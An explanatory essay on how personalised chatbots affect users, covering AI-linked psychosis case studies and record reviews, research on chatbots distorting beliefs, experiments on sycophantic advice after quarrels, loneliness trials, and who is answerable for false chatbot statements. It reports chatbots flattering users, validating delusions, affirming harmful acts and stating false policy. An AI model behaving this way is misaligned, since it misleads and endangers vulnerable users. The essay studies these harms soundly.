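### Causing an illness, worsening it or appearing in it

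Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. A chatbot could make a healthy person psychotic, worsen an existing illness, or merely appear in the delusions of someone whose illness it neither caused nor worsened. Technology has long appeared in delusions. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them.

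Individual cases rarely show which of these happened. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He had already been diagnosed with psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot, so his heavy use can't explain how the illness began. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. They attribute the episode itself to substances, as the title indicates.

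*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, but also with a fever, confusion and a week of total insomnia, and doctors investigated extensively for a physical illness.

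In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre. They found 73 people with a psychotic disorder whose notes contained relevant mentions of AI. In 28 of them, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

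Among the 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and become the focus of the delusion in six. It seemed to have brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and one case fitted no category. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than in the other groups. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possible explanation is that doctors ask more about recent habits when someone first becomes ill.

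A Danish study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. Aarhus University's *New research* says the team screened the records of nearly 54,000 people, and PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that delusions had worsened in 11 of the 38. Some other patients seemed to benefit, using chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. The lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, thinks most harmful cases go unrecorded, but also that growing awareness among staff explains part of the recent rise in recorded cases.

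*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 95 first-hand accounts of harm and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Four of the accounts mentioned a death by suicide. People volunteered these accounts because they believed a chatbot had done harm, so the collection can't show how often harm occurs or what would have happened without the chatbot.

A controlled trial could show whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis, but it would mean giving vulnerable people a chatbot that affirms delusions, which Mehta and colleagues consider unethical. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the psychiatric literature, concludes that existing evidence can't establish either effect and that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. The review is right that neither effect is proven, but the records and chat logs make it considerably more plausible that chatbots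 worsen psychosis than that they cause it on their own. Doctors needn't wait for proof before asking patients about their chatbots.

### How many users show signs of psychosis or mania?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people.

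Estimates of something so rare are fragile, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose, as an invented example, that five users in every 10,000 really show such signs, and that a very accurate detector catches four of them and wrongly flags three of the other 9,995. It would produce OpenAI's figure of 0.07% but be wrong about three of the seven people it flagged. OpenAI's estimate also includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure harm that ChatGPT caused.

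Bergson and colleagues say that their figure, 0.013% of patients receiving mental health care, agrees with OpenAI's. This offers little reassurance, because the OpenAI figure close to theirs is a share of messages, while its figure for users is 0.07%.

The risk also varies by model. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. Of the 28 American cases, 24 entered the records after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. This timing is consistent with GPT-4o's reputation for sycophancy, but also with a rise in the number of people using chatbots.

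### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Clinical records miss people who become misinformed without becoming ill. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such people in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used Claude itself to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages.

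The study defined "reality distortion potential" as a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality. The potential was mild if, for example, the chatbot left a mistaken statistic uncorrected, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. Severe potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 76 in every 100,000. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of that belief.

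Most often the chatbot validated what the user already thought, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED". It rarely fabricated anything outright. The distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, and Martin's chatbot has only his account of that.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true even when the user had apparently come to believe something false. But ratings were below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that showed signs of going against their values. The difference may be because people often notice when a message they sent has backfired, but don't know when a belief they hold is false.

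This doesn't prove that users prefer distortion, because we don't know how they would have rated a more accurate reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of model Anthropic uses to score replies during training. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering answers to 360 prompts designed to invite them.

The study judged each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow a belief from one chat to the next or test the effect of memory. It probably missed people who acted on a false belief and never mentioned it. Classification errors, however, could inflate the figures. The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but with rates below one in a thousand, counting a few moderate cases as severe would noticeably raise them.

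### Separate facts, or the same ones for everybody?

Martin's sister may have a chatbot too, and it may be telling her that Martin is the unreasonable one. Each would then have a sympathetic account of the quarrel that the other never sees. Du calls such a chatbot a "digital echo chamber". If many people receive answers fitted to their beliefs, they could end up with too few shared facts to argue about. Social media feeds at least select from posts that other people can read and challenge, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for one reader.

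Formal models give this fear some support. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, users who began with identical beliefs and talked to the same chatbot ended up at opposite extremes by chance. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief nevertheless stays the same. If 1,000 such users each thought a rumour 20% likely to be true, about 200 would eventually become almost certain that it was true and 800 almost certain that it was false.

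Experiments on people have found similar effects. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Steve Rathje and co-authors, who found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The conversations also made participants think themselves more intelligent. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao found that people asked more one-sided questions when searching with a chatbot than with an ordinary search engine, especially if the chatbot reinforced their views.

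None of these experiments tested a long-term profile. The closest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, who sometimes found a modest match between a model's explanations of policy and a student's own politics. This falls short of showing that chatbots give different people different pictures of reality.

There is also evidence that chatbots make people more alike. Hundreds of millions of people use a handful of models trained on much of the same text. Maurice Jakesch and co-authors showed in 2023 that a writing assistant that favoured one view of social media shifted its users' opinions towards that view. If everyone used the same assistant, it would push them all in the same direction. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and co-authors found sustained drops in the diversity of real conversations with GPT models after new versions came out, though the timing doesn't prove that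 the models were responsible. Becoming more alike can also make people's views more accurate, as when conversations with a chatbot reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

Both effects could be real, because they may apply to different kinds of question. When someone asks about vaccine safety, a model can draw on a great deal of text that can outweigh the user's hints, and the user can compare the answer with other sources. But if Martin asks about his sister, the model has little to go on except his description and whatever its memory has kept of it. Personalised chatbots might therefore lead people to agree more about public facts but less about what their relatives, colleagues and neighbours have done. Testing this would require following similar groups for months, some with memory switched on and some without, and asking them both kinds of question.

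## Does heavy use of a personalised chatbot weaken ties with other people?

A chatbot that has heard only Martin's side of the quarrel can affect his relationship with his sister as well as his beliefs about her. He might spend the evening discussing her with the chatbot instead of ringing her or seeing a friend who might tell him to ring her. If this happens often enough, he may end up with fewer people to talk to, even if everything the chatbot told him was sensible.

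The simplest concern is that chatbots take up time users could spend with other people, and companion apps that make it awkward to say goodbye take up more of it. The other concern is the kind of company a chatbot provides. It usually takes the user's side, is available at any hour and never needs a favour. The psychologist Ruo-Ning Li suspects that this last trait makes chatbots poor company. In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Li argues that people feel they matter when they give support as well as receive it.

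A chatbot could also change what its user expects of friends. Koetsier's *AI Friends* describes research from Aalto University suggesting that unconditional support from a chatbot makes human relationships seem more burdensome, because they take effort and sometimes disappoint. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Living with AI Companions* that when someone turns to a chatbot for company, the people around them have less company too.

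A chatbot might instead help Martin calm down and word an apology, and then he would see more of his sister. Which happens depends a lot on what he would otherwise have done with the hour. Memory could plausibly strengthen either effect, since a chatbot that remembers last week's argument is easier to confide in. One large British trial varied memory, but most of the studies below did not, so their results can't be used to separate its effect from that of chatbots in general.

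### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and seven open models. The researchers gave them 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They added 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where readers had said yes. An LLM labelled the replies, and the score was

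endorsement rate = replies that affirm the action / (replies that affirm it + replies that don't).

The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, because human approval of the Reddit posts was 0% by design and a relative increase from zero is undefined. On the advice questions, human replies affirmed the action 39% of the time, so a gap of 48 points would put the models at about 87%. The models sided with the writers of 51% of the Reddit posts. The score leaves out replies with no explicit verdict, and for a typical model only 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice questions had one.

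The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the writer they weren't in the wrong, praised their intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the forum and read one reply that either approved of or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with an approving or a critical chatbot over eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising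 or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with approving replies than with critical ones, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
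| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The percentages are changes in an average rating, so the last one doesn't mean that a tenth of people refused to apologise. The figures imply that people in the live chat rated how right they were at about 4.2 on average with the critical chatbot and 5.2 with the approving one.

A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to either rating, and neither did participants' beliefs about whether a person or an AI had written the reply. They trusted the supposed AI less, but this distrust evidently didn't protect them. Participants also preferred approving replies, rating them about 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they were 13% more willing to return to the approving chatbot than to the critical one.

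The approving replies were less likely to mention how the other person saw the conflict, which may explain part of the effect. In an exploratory analysis of messages written to the other person, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

### How far the experiments reach

Participants stated their intentions after one short session, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone in the live chat later rang the person they had quarrelled with. The chatbots had no profile or memory of the participants. Most models agree more readily with a user when they have that user's profile, so a personalised chatbot might have a larger effect, but these experiments didn't test one.

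Every participant received either approval or criticism, with no neutral group for comparison, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot, which gave people reasons to apologise that they might not have thought of themselves.

In the imagined conflicts, Reddit readers had blamed the writer and GPT-4o had not, so the approval was probably unwarranted. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the right. Someone whose brother has treated them badly may be correct to feel less inclined to apologise. The live chat was the more realistic experiment, but it is weaker evidence that approval misled people.

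Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a different objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter in *Science*. Meng accepted that the experiments establish a causal effect but questioned the human baseline, because highly rated comments from strangers may be a poor guide to ordinary social life, where people flatter each other too. Meng added that a less sycophantic chatbot might also seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. Simanaitis (2026) quotes the letter at length in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

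In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral, and crowdworkers' judgements gave similar results. They left open whether close friends would agree more or less than strangers. On empathy, they pointed to the experiment that varied warmth separately from approval. Its results suggest a chatbot could keep a friendly tone while disagreeing.

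Meng's objection weakens the 49% figure much more than it weakens the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply and needed no human baseline. It is also relevant to displacement, because if Martin's friends would have taken his side anyway, he doesn't lose as much honest advice by asking a chatbot instead. But he probably knows that his friends are biased in his favour, whereas participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

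### Lonely people choose chatbots

In some surveys, people who use chatbots for company are lonelier than people who don't. This could happen even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, because lonely people may be more likely to use them. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and that half of them use a companion chatbot, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Then 100 of the 180 users are lonely (56%), but only 100 of the 820 non-users are (12%).

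Following the same people over time lets researchers see which change came first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more emotional isolation, which the survey measured with one question. People who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict a drop in that score.

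Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small in both directions, and cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could cause it. For example, moving to a new city might lead someone to start talking to a chatbot in the first month and to feel isolated by the fourth.

### Trials of daily conversation

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who talks to a chatbot, and about what. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by MIT and OpenAI, in which researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

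Over the month, participants' average loneliness fell by about 0.02 points on a scale of one to four, and their socialising fell by about the same amount on a scale of nought to five. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so something else, such as the holidays, may have caused these changes.

The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence, and they were small too. People who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. At average levels of use, people who used either voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who used text.

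In the trial's best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which can't account for later changes, such as a relationship ending in the second week. So the trial doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, although reports of the trial often suggest it did.

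A much larger French trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), did compare chatbot conversations with ordinary life. Half of the participants were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 12,365 adults took part. The chatbot group found their conversations pleasant but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

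This is the most direct evidence that personal conversations with a chatbot can reduce contact with other people, but the effect may be slight. The sample was large enough for even a very small difference to be statistically significant. In the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers calculated that they could detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which is far too small to notice in a friend.

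It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the chatbot. The control group had no daily task, and thinking about one's problems every day for a month might lower anyone's mood, even without a chatbot. Fréget himself suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". That would fit the MIT and OpenAI result, where personal topics were the ones associated with more loneliness.

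### A friendly manner or a good memory

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) separated a warm manner from a memory of the user, two features that companion apps usually combine. Their 2,028 British participants talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Only half had a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations.

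To vary the manner, the researchers changed the numbers inside the model as it wrote:

new internal state = ordinary internal state + λ × v.

Here v is a direction in the model's internal activity associated with trying to form a relationship, for example by joking, confiding or claiming to have feelings. The multiplier λ sets how strongly v is applied. At +1 the chatbot was effusive, at 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal. This method gives finer control than a written instruction, and users can't override it through conversation.

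Giving the chatbot a memory made surprisingly little difference. Participants noticed it, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. Those with the remembering chatbot saw it as slightly more of a friend (three points on a 100-point scale), but they didn't enjoy it more, and their emotional and social health was no different. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions still seemed 13 points more personalised, so warmth can make a chatbot seem personalised even when it remembers nothing about the user.

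The chatbot's manner had clearer effects. Compared with colder versions, relationship-seeking ones left people 6 points sadder out of 100 when conversations ended, and increased their desire for future AI companionship by almost as much. People also found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, but this difference shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, about 0.5, while the most effusive version put people off.

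Kirk and colleagues found that about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more but like it less over the month, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependence. The relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters. These figures reflect changes in people's answers to weekly questions, not diagnoses of addiction.

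Despite the growing attachment, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or on a combined measure of loneliness and social contact. The topic had a small effect on emotional health, which ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse in people who discussed personal matters than in those who discussed politics. A comparison with people who had talked to the chatbot only once suggested that political conversations had helped slightly and personal ones had had no effect. This explanation is tentative because people were not randomly assigned to the one-session group.

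The trial is good evidence that using a chatbot with memory for a month does little to weaken people's ties with others. It can't show what happens after several years, or when a chatbot combines its memory with a stored profile and the user's email.

### When companion chatbots relieve loneliness

In other experiments, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, the benefit of a 15-minute conversation depended on how the chatbot behaved. An unhelpful chatbot had no effect, a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and an empathetic one had the largest effect. People who talked to the empathetic chatbot every day for a week also felt better.

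The trial by Li and colleagues found less benefit over a longer period. Every day for two weeks, 296 first-year students at a Canadian university either texted another new student they didn't know, chatted with a bot called Sam that the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% among those who used Sam, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Writing in a journal reduced loneliness as much as using Sam did.

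Sam reduced students' negative moods after a conversation and expressed more empathy than the human partners. But students were more likely to show care in return when talking to a person, which fits Li's view that giving support matters. They were also more likely to stay in touch with the other student after the study than to keep using Sam.

These findings conflict mostly over how long relief lasts. Someone who feels better right after a chat may be just as lonely a few days later. A questionnaire given straight after the conversation will pick up the relief, while one that asks about the past fortnight will pick up the continuing loneliness. The results also depend on what people do instead of using the chatbot, as the table shows.

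| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Personal topics against free choice | 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale of 1 to 4 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warm chatbot against cold | No significant difference in social health |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 28 days | Chatbot against ordinary life | Lonelier |
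| UBC Psychology | 296 | 2 weeks | Chatbot against a journal, or a stranger | Same as the journal, worse than the stranger |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | Replika against word games | No significant difference in loneliness |

In the last trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), participants either used Replika or played games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health. But only 155 people finished, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the larger studies.

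The more human-like participants found Replika, the more they said it had affected their relationships with family and friends, mostly for the better. Their scores on a separate scale of social health showed no such pattern. Halfway through the study, the Replika group also wanted company and support more than the word-game group did. The chatbot may have encouraged them to seek people out, or it may have left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

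### A year on Character.AI

The longest of these trials lasted only a month, but Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for an average of 12 months. They surveyed 1,182 adults at the start and reached 439 of them again.

Many people came to use chatbots in more personal ways over time. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used the platform most intensively at the start were more likely to confide in chatbots a year later, whatever their original reason for using it.

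Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers estimated the effect of displacement by multiplying the two links:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

The first number links intensity of use to time with people, and the second links time with people to well-being. All three numbers are in standard deviations. Someone whose use was well above average would have very slightly lower well-being by this route. This difference is far too small to explain a serious decline in one person's well-being, although it could matter somewhat across millions of users.

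The study also can't show that chatbots replaced human contact. Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with others in person only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use. People may have turned to chatbots because their friends had already drifted away. Early chatbot use had no direct link with later well-being after the researchers accounted for later use. Nearly two-thirds of participants dropped out, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them, and the heaviest users were less likely to return. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but it can't recover the missing answers.

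### People with little company to lose

Displacement does harm only if the chatbot replaces something better. The French participants had friends and family, and they gave up time with them. For a widower who sees nobody on weekdays, an hour with a chatbot may replace an hour of television. Someone whose disability makes it hard to leave home, or who cannot hear well enough to enjoy a crowded room, may value company by text at their own pace.

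This is the strongest case for companion chatbots, but the trials do little to test it because they recruited students or broad samples of adults, most of whom presumably had other people to talk to. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the study with Sam, told UBC Psychology that chatbots might be more valuable to isolated people such as the elderly. Osmonbekov reports that loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot in a New York pilot programme. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people may join such programmes when they feel at their worst, and some would have felt better later anyway. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger says that what a chatbot offers is "not nothing", although she thinks it can't replace human relationships.

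In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who already socialised little socialised slightly less after a month of personal conversations with a chatbot. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026), reporting on an earlier Stanford study of Character.AI users, describes a similar concern about people with small social networks. That study observed everyday use, so it cannot easily separate the effects of using a chatbot from the fact that isolated people have more reason to look for a companion.

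The effect of chatbots on people with social anxiety is especially hard to predict. Someone who dreads phone calls could rehearse one with a chatbot and then make it, or could find the chatbot so much easier that they stop making calls. If some users improved and others withdrew, the average might show no effect. A useful trial would recruit socially anxious people and count the calls they make, as well as asking how they feel.

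It seems wrong to tell isolated people to give up a chatbot that comforts them because friends might be better, when they have no friends. But the student trial compared the chatbot with text messages from a stranger, which are easy to arrange. Where a university or care home could put lonely people in touch with each other, a chatbot would be a poor substitute.

### Teenagers

A 2025 survey by Robb and Mann for Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children's use of media, found that about three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. Zhang and colleagues report that more than half used one at least a few times a month. According to Cheng and colleagues, nearly a third of teenagers in the same survey said they talked to an AI instead of a person about serious matters.

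The last survey figure probably includes some displacement, where a chatbot takes the place of a person, but it doesn't show how much. A 15-year-old who tells a chatbot about being bullied might otherwise have told a friend, a parent or nobody at all, and only in the first two cases has the chatbot taken someone's place.

The trials in the table can't settle the matter, because they studied adults and university students. Li's first-year students are the closest in age to younger teenagers, and two weeks with a supportive chatbot neither helped nor harmed them much. Younger teenagers may respond differently. Most adults who turn to a chatbot after a quarrel have made up with friends many times, but a 13-year-old is still learning how. If a chatbot reliably tells her that her friend was in the wrong, she may get less practice at apologising, and that might not show up in a loneliness questionnaire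 for years.

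## Who is answerable for a chatbot's words when the user helped shape it?

Suppose Martin asks his chatbot again whether his sister is taking their father's money. It falsely says that she is, and he tells the rest of the family. Nobody at the company wrote that reply or read it before Martin did. The model produced it from its training, the company's instructions and a saved memory that began as Martin's suspicion. His sister has good reason to complain, but it isn't obvious who should answer for the reply.

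Being answerable can mean owing an explanation, having to correct a mistake, having to pay for the damage or deserving blame. These don't always go together. A company might have to correct a false statement even if it took every reasonable precaution.

### What each party knew and could change

| Party | What it could know beforehand | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the model endorses false claims, with and without a user profile | Training and the design of the memory system |
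| Deployer (often the same company) | Who uses the chatbot, and for what | Instructions, default settings and warnings |
| Martin | What he had told the chatbot, and how little evidence he had | His questions, his custom instructions and the memories he can see |
| The model | The text in its prompt, if models know anything | The wording of the reply |

None of them had all the relevant information. The developer could measure how much profiles increase unwarranted agreement, but it knew nothing about this family. Martin couldn't tell how a saved note would affect the answer, though he could have looked at a bank statement. Personalisation makes the problem worse because a reply now depends partly on one user's history. The company usually hasn't read that history, and the user may be able to see only some of what the system has stored.

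The model is the least promising candidate for liability, since it has no money and punishing it would achieve nothing. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions a Delaware plan to grant corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, which could come closer to making a machine answerable. Such a firm could pay compensation if it had assets, but its owners might use it to protect their own money from claims.

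### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that nobody may be responsible. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. For ordinary products, this principle gives clear answers. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. The user learns from the instructions, written or implied, what the product will do, and so takes over control of it from the manufacturer.

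Machines that learn in use don't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and nobody in the building told it to ignore the executive. Matthias concludes that blaming the manufacturer or anyone in the building would be unjust. He also thinks society can't give up such machines, so it faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

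A chatbot with memory usually keeps the same weights, but its behaviour also depends on what it has stored from earlier conversations. Matthias says that as designers lose influence over a machine, its environment, in which he includes users, gains influence. With a personalised chatbot, much of that influence comes from one user.

The argument is stronger for a single reply than for the decision to offer the service, because a company can often predict how many replies will go wrong without knowing which ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one reply in 100,000 falsely accused somebody. A service that sent ten million replies a day could then expect about 100 false accusations daily. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a particular machine will behave correctly, but a company doesn't need that guarantee to decide whether 100 false accusations a day are acceptable.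 In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, though he calls this "a different point".

His claim that society can't do without learning machines is also less convincing here. He had in mind tasks such as diagnosing cancer where no specialist is available. A chatbot can answer questions without a memory, so a company that switches memory on by default has made a choice it can be asked to justify.

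Some critics go further and hold that a company is answerable for everything an unpredictable system produces, however careful it has been, simply because it chose to deploy the system. This would give Martin's sister someone to turn to and the company a reason to reduce errors. But it would also treat careful and careless companies alike, which is unfair when assigning blame. It is less unfair when deciding who pays, since a company can insure itself and spread the cost among its customers. To deserve blame, a company must have done more than deploy the system, such as ignoring evidence that a memory feature records suspicions as facts.

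Holding the company answerable doesn't excuse the user. Martin repeated a serious accusation without checking it, and he is responsible for that whatever the company owes his sister.

### Do a user's settings amount to consent?

A company might reply that Martin chose a chatbot that takes his side. His consent could shift responsibility to him only if he understood the risk, was free to refuse it and was capable of judging it at the time. Even then, he could accept risks only for himself.

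An informed adult can partly meet these conditions. If Martin wrote "Be supportive and skip the lectures" in his custom instructions, he can hardly complain that the chatbot is less critical than he would like. But he didn't ask the system to store his suspicions as facts. Leaving a default setting on is weaker evidence of consent than writing an instruction, and Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had created nearly all the saved memories they studied without any user request that they could detect. If Martin regularly read his saved memories and knew how they could skew the chatbot's answers, he would bear more responsibility for his own mistaken beliefs, but his sister would still not have consented to any of this.

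A 13-year-old can choose the same settings and understand every word of them, but she is less able to judge what months of constant agreement might do to her friendships. A parent can approve her use of the app, but not what the chatbot says in conversations the parent hasn't seen. The company is therefore mainly responsible for which settings a child can choose. It has a better excuse if she lied about her age, unless she keeps mentioning her homework and her eighth-grade teacher.

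For someone in a mental health crisis, the timing of their instructions to a chatbot matters most. A person who is well might sensibly tell it not to suggest therapy every time they mention a bad day. If they become manic six months later, the same instruction could suppress the advice they most need. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, sets out allegations about a man who believed he had found a cure for sleep apnoea. When people close to him asked him to see a professional, he consulted GPT-4o, which allegedly told him he was a "level 10 in sanity". OpenAI's automated safety system had allegedly flagged him as dangerous by August 2025.

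If those allegations are true, the company had by then received a warning, and the user's earlier settings did not excuse it from acting on that warning. But a diagnosis alone shouldn't override someone's choices, since many people with a mental illness are able to judge how they want a chatbot to talk to them. Watching for signs of a crisis also means analysing private conversations. Product liability law governs whether people injured in such cases can recover damages and whether a company can blame the user for misusing the product.

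### An airline and its chatbot

Courts have had to decide who answers for a chatbot's false statements without first settling the philosophical question. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that stated the opposite. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

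To succeed, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement caused a loss. The tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all of this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". In its view, a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

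The link to the correct policy didn't help Air Canada, because the airline couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. It also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

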